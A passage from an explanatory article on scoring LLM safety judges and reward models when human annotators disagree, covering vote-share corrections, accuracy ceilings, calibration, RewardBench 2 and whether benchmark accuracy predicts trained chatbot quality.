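If 60% of doctors would call a response unsafe and 40% would call it safe, a judge that flags it is neither right nor wrong, so the error rates r0 and r1 have no meaning for that response. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, settles their disagreements. With a majority vote, the correction recovers the share of responses that a majority would call unsafe, which can hide a large minority who disagree.

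Prediction-powered inference adapts better because it corrects an average, and the values being averaged don't have to be 0 or 1. The evaluator can replace each expert verdict with the share of annotators who object to the response. Suppose this share averages 12% in the gold subset, and the judge flags 9% of the gold responses and 8% of the full test. The original method then estimates that an average of 8% + (12% − 9%), or 11%, of annotators would object to one of the model's responses. If the evaluator draws annotators at random from the chosen population, one per gold response is enough to estimate that average, but not to show which responses divide people.

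Chen, Lu and colleagues tested a related case in simulations where the judge gave a rating of 1, 2 or 3 and the true quality was a continuous number. PPI++ and the other corrected methods produced intervals that contained the true average about as often as intended. The intervals were narrowest when the method estimated the quality level for each rating separately, instead of assuming that quality rises in equal steps. An evaluator could treat a judge's safety ratings the same way, but would still have to decide whose votes to count.

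## Scoring reward models against uncertain preferences

The choice of whose votes to count also matters when testing a reward model, because many of its labels are preferences. In one pair from a widely used Anthropic dataset, someone asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses just ask what kind of running or programme the person has in mind. The annotator had to pick one, so the dataset records one of two nearly identical replies as better. Training a chatbot with a reward model is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on this dataset, and the models' scores for the two replies differed by only 0.003 on average.

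### From a score difference to a probability

Only the difference between the two scores matters in the Bradley–Terry formula, which can also take this form:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

A difference of 0.003 gives a probability of 50.1%, a difference of 0.85 gives 70%, and a difference of 4.60 gives 99%.

Benchmark accuracy doesn't account for these probabilities. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A in every pair in a test. One reward model gives A a probability of 70% each time, and another gives it 99%. Both always rank A higher, so they have the same accuracy, although the second is badly overconfident.

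Training does use the probabilities. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the recorded choice. This is a proper score, so a model trained on many individual votes gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the true vote shares.

Some researchers have begun to test the probabilities, though against labels that mark one response as correct. *WildReward* (2026) fits the conversion from scores to probabilities on half of a set of RM-Bench pairs and tests it on the other half. On average, the predicted probabilities were within 3 percentage points of the actual accuracy. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) applies a similar test to Bradley–Terry reward models on RewardBench 2. These tests check whether a model that assigns a probability of 70% is right seven times in ten. A model could do well on them and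 still be badly calibrated on matters of taste, where 70% should mean that seven people in ten prefer the response.

### The best possible score against one annotator

Suppose people split 90/10 on half of the pairs and 60/40 on the other half, and one randomly chosen person labels each pair. A reward model has no information about who that person was, so it does best by always choosing the more popular response. This scores 90% on the first half and 60% on the second, or 75% overall. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same rule for emotion labels, where the accuracy ceiling is the average share of the most popular label.

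Two random annotators agree on 82% of the 90/10 pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) and 52% of the 60/40 pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), which averages 67%. The reward model agrees with a random annotator more often than this because it always picks the response most annotators prefer, whereas each annotator is sometimes in the minority.

*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one measured property. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels agreed with them on new items with a κ of about 0.35, compared with 0.16 between the annotators themselves. In further simulations, this result usually held even when the annotators had different standards, but it could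 fail if the model lacked information that the annotators used.

Agreement does limit what the ceiling can be, as a short derivation shows. Let d be the larger vote share on a pair minus the smaller one, so d is 0.8 for a 90/10 split. The best possible accuracy on that pair is (1 + d)/2, and the chance that two annotators agree is (1 + d²)/2. Because d lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of d² and at most the square root of that average. If two annotators from the same pool agree on a share A of the pairs, then

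A ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

An agreement rate of 67% therefore implies a ceiling between 67% and 79%, and the ceiling in the example is 75%. The ceiling equals the agreement rate only if every pair is either unanimous or evenly split.

### Do the older datasets have a ceiling of 70%?

Lambert and colleagues wrote in the RewardBench paper that older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, have accuracy ceilings between 60% and 70% because annotators disagree. They cite Wang and colleagues, who instead report that annotators agree about 60% to 70% of the time.

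Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time in a project on following instructions. By the derivation above, the ceiling is at most 75.5% for the first rate and 83.6% for the second. Neither rate fits the datasets exactly, because the first measures agreement between two different groups of annotators and the second doesn't come from the OpenAI summaries used in RewardBench.

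RewardBench's results are stronger evidence against a 70% ceiling. The best reward model scored 75.7% on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and another scored 76.7% on 9,000 pairs of OpenAI summaries. With that many pairs, the standard error is about half a percentage point. Some reward models had trained on other parts of the same datasets, but that would only help them learn what these annotators tend to prefer. To beat the ceiling by more than chance, a model would need information about the test votes. Unless test pairs leaked into the training data, both ceilings must be around 75% or higher.

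An evaluator who believed in the 70% ceiling might stop using the dataset once a model reached that score. Richie and colleagues warn that this wastes expensive labels. They cite researchers who built a new word-similarity test because models had reached the annotators' level of agreement on the old ones.

### Why few votes make the ceiling look too high

Averaging the observed majority shares overestimates the ceiling when each pair has only a few votes. Three people can only split 3–0 or 2–1, so the observed majority share is always at least two-thirds, even on a pair that divides the population 60/40. In the earlier example, three votes per pair would give an estimated ceiling of 83.5% on average, compared with a true ceiling of 75%.

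Inoshita studied this problem with GoEmotions, a dataset with about 3.4 annotators per text. Estimates of the share of a classifier's mistakes that no classifier could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%, depending on the statistical method. Inoshita cautiously concludes that at least about a third of the mistakes were unavoidable.

*TASTE: A Designer-Annotated Multi-Dimensional Preference Dataset* (2026) has the same problem. It covers graphic design and is unrelated to the benchmark of safety proposals with the same name. Five designers compared each pair of designs and split 3–2 on 46.6% of the pairs. The paper reports a ceiling of 74.1%, which is the average share of the five who sided with the majority. If the designers had chosen by tossing coins, the same calculation would have given 69%, even though no model could then predict a new designer's choices with better than 50%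 accuracy.

The published splits imply that two designers agree on 57.6% of the pairs, so the ceiling for predicting a new designer's choices is between 57.6% and 69.5%. But the paper scored models against the majority of the five designers, which is easier to predict than one vote. If designers in the population split 69.5/30.5 on every pair, always choosing the more popular design would match that majority 83% of the time. The nine existing models in the main comparison scored 49.9% to 54.3%, so disagreement among designers is unlikely to be the main reason for their low scores.

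### One person's vote or the population's vote share

A forecaster has to decide whether a temperature forecast is for one weather station or for the average over a grid square. Similarly, an evaluator of reward models has to decide whether the model is predicting one person's vote or the population's vote share.

With votes, unlike with temperatures, the same number is the best forecast of one person's vote and the best estimate of the true vote share. If 70% of people prefer response A, there is a 70% chance that a random person prefers it. But the scores mean different things, because a perfect forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against one random vote and a squared error of 0 against the true vote share.

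The best forecast changes if the reference is a majority label. A panel of three people drawn from this population chooses A 78.4% of the time, so a forecast of 78.4% gets the best expected score. With a very large panel, the best forecast is close to 100%.

It also changes if the evaluator wants to predict what a particular person prefers. *RMGAP* (2026) states a preference in each prompt and counts the response that fits it as correct. This removes much of the disagreement, but the result doesn't show how well a reward model predicts preferences that people haven't stated.

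*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) calculates Bradley–Terry probabilities for each annotator, then averages them into a pooled probability. Suppose half of the annotators have a score difference of 3 in favour of A, and the other half have a difference of 1 in favour of B. The first half choose A 95% of the time and the second half 27%, so the pooled probability is 61%. Averaging the score differences first gives 1 in favour of A, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to 73%. A reward model that learned the average scores would therefore overestimate how often the annotators choose A. The pooled probability also depends on who is in the pool, as Jha found when comparing experts with crowdworkers.

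### Correcting the score for a small number of votes

If the target is the population vote share, the evaluator can score a forecast f by its squared distance from the observed share v. But a share based on a few votes differs from the population share p by chance. With m independent votes,

average of (f − v)² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)/m

If p is 0.7 and there are three votes, the second term is 0.07, so even a perfect forecast gets a score of 0.07 on average. As with Bowler's correction for wind forecasts, the evaluator can subtract the expected error. The population share p is unknown, but v(1 − v)/(m − 1) has the right average:

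corrected score = (f − v)² − v(1 − v)/(m − 1)

The table shows all the possible results for a forecast of 70% when the population share is also 70%:

| Votes for A | Chance of this result | Squared error | Amount subtracted | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 34.3% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 2 of 3 | 44.1% | 0.001 | 0.111 | −0.110 |
| 1 of 3 | 18.9% | 0.134 | 0.111 | 0.023 |
| 0 of 3 | 2.7% | 0.490 | 0 | 0.490 |
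| Average | | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0 |

The overconfident reward model that assigns a probability of 99% has an average squared error of 0.154 before the correction and 0.084 after it. Without the correction, its error looks only about twice that of a model that is exactly right.

*Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2020) presents this correction for medical images labelled by several experts. It calls the uncorrected measure "severely biased". In simulations with a perfect forecaster, the correction brought the measured error close to zero, even with two labels per item. No published reward-model benchmark seems to use the correction, so using it to score reward models is a proposal.

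Two votes per pair are enough if there are many pairs. With two votes on each of 1,000 pairs, all with an underlying preference split of 70/30, the perfect forecaster's corrected score has a standard error of about 0.007. That is small compared with the overconfident model's corrected score of 0.084.

With one vote per pair, the correction can't be computed because it divides by m − 1, which is zero. No other formula can replace it without further assumptions. Suppose a reward model predicts 70% for A on every pair. In one population, people split 70/30 in favor of A on each pair, so the model's squared error is zero. In another, everyone prefers A on 70% of the pairs and everyone prefers B on the rest, so the model's squared error is 0.21. With one vote per pair, both populations produce about 70% votes for A, so the evaluator can't tell which population the votes came from.

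Single votes are still enough to compare reward models. The unwanted term becomes p(1 − p), which depends only on the pair, so it cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's Brier score from another's. An evaluator can also check whether A wins about 70% of the votes on pairs where the forecast is 70%. Mimori and colleagues' single-label formula for this check is the same as one meteorologists had already published. But with only single votes, the evaluator can't measure how far a model is from the true vote shares, or how much of its error better training could remove.

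The correction also assumes that the annotators are a random sample of the population and vote independently. It accounts for the small number of votes but doesn't correct for careless ones. If annotators mistakenly pick the response they like less 10% of the time, a true share of 70% becomes 66%, and collecting more votes won't change that.

There is some suitable data, but not much. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) calculates vote shares for four public datasets of roughly 8,000 to 40,000 comparisons each, and compares reward models trained on those shares with others trained on majority labels. For a pair with a 60/40 vote split, training on the vote share favours a score difference of 0.41, while training on the majority label always rewards a larger difference, as if everyone agreed.

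### How newer benchmarks deal with disagreement

For *REWARDBENCH 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) mostly tried to avoid disagreement. They chose questions on which one response is clearly better, because they considered human preferences too subjective a target. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had put to chatbots. A program checks whether responses follow precise instructions, and a factual label counts only if two language models agree on it. In the safety questions, the researchers tried to avoid cases where users might disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the labels clearer but leave out many of the borderline cases that a reward model has to score in use. Land and Bikel's audit showed that some errors remained.

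Most items have one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench, and the format probably explains part of the drop. For example, if a model ranked the good response above each bad one 90% of the time, and these comparisons were independent, it would rank the good response above all three only 73% of the time.

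One section, called Ties, does take the size of the scores into account. It has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. If a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 2.0, it does well because the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the two right answers. A model that gave "green" 2.1 would still rank the answers correctly, but it would score "red" far above an equally correct answer.

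*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents Preference Proxy Evaluations, which keeps human preferences and adds a separate test with checkable answers. The human part has 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, and its accuracy score leaves out ties. The other part has 2,555 prompts, such as mathematics and coding problems, with 32 responses each. The researchers mostly dropped prompts where fewer than 10% of the responses were correct. This probably also removed many questions with wrong answer keys, since almost every response to such a question is marked wrong.

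Frick and colleagues argue that using votes from many people reduces the effect of individual noise. That makes the average score more precise, but each comparison still has only one vote, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown. The best result in the 2024 paper, 68.6% from a group of LLM judges, could be close to that limit or well below it.

More recent results suggest the ceiling varies by subject. *DualEval* (2026) tested a company's private reward model on Chatbot Arena prompts where people had chosen a winner. The model predicted the winner in 87.5% of 120 mathematics comparisons but only 73.9% of 195 coding comparisons. A public reward model scored 70.8% and 57.3%, respectively. People may agree more about mathematics because they can check the answer, but the private model may also just be better at mathematics.

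### Does benchmark accuracy predict the trained chatbot?

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they use the model to improve a chatbot. Frick and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce better chatbots, using nine reward models. Each one scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, producing its own set of preference pairs. They then trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the preferred responses more likely. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting chatbots without knowing which was which, casting 12,190 votes.

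The trained chatbots' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the original model's was 1178. On the usual rating scale, the 44-point gap means that the best trained chatbot would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine trained chatbots were rated slightly below the original, but the differences were within the margin of error.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of these ratings. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the ratings, but with nine models the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared many measures, which makes the best one look better than it is. A reward model's ability to reproduce people's ranking of 20 chatbots predicted almost none of the variation in the ratings. Such a ranking averages over thousands of comparisons, whereas DPO uses the reward model's choices on individual prompts.

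Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. The researchers had chosen reward models that already did well on RewardBench, and a correlation within such a narrow group can easily differ from the one across all reward models, so the result doesn't mean that a higher score makes a reward model worse.

Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models, including weaker ones, choose the best of 16 responses to questions from tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. The correlation is this high partly because the models varied so widely. Many of the tests also have checkable answers, so the result is weaker evidence about preferences on which people disagree.

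The connection was weaker when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO, a method that repeatedly generates new responses, scores them and adjusts the chatbot accordingly. Very poor reward models produced worse chatbots, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models gave poor results because they were built from a different version of the language model than the chatbot was. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for training a good chatbot, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

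High average accuracy can also hide a weak area that training exploits, and one such area can do a lot of damage. In Frick and colleagues' data, a reward model's results in its weakest categories predicted the ratings slightly better than its average did. Malik and colleagues cite evidence that training also depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary between responses to the same prompt, which accuracy doesn't measure.

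### Why noise fades in training but stays in a fixed test

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that a good chatbot often doesn't need a perfectly accurate reward model. The labels used to train the reward model don't need to be perfectly accurate either, provided their errors are random. Suppose the training data contain thousands of similar pairs on which 70% of people prefer the more careful response, and annotators mistakenly choose the response they don't prefer 10% of the time. The recorded share falls to 66%, and the ideal score difference falls from 0.85 to 0.66. The reward model is less confident, but it still scores the careful response higher.

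A fixed test counts each label separately. If the test has 1,000 such pairs with one vote each, about 340 labels will favour the less careful response. A reward model that always chooses the more careful one loses those 340 points every time the evaluator runs the test. A reward model can therefore learn the majority preference from noisy votes, then lose points for following it on a test with the same kind of noise.

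Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much noise training can tolerate. They sorted Anthropic's training pairs by how strongly their ten reward models agreed with the labels, then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the least agreement did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Yet the original ten models, which had learned from all of this data, identified the doubtful labels well enough that reversing the worst ones improved training.

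These doubtful labels could be mistakes or minority preferences, and the experiment doesn't show which. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the 500 most doubtful labels in a separate validation set, but its judgments may reflect majority preferences. GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set used in the analysis, so part of the new reward models' improvement may only reflect closer agreement with GPT-4.

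Training doesn't average out a bias that most annotators share, such as a preference for confident answers. A reward model that learns this bias can score higher on a test labelled by the same people, as model D did.
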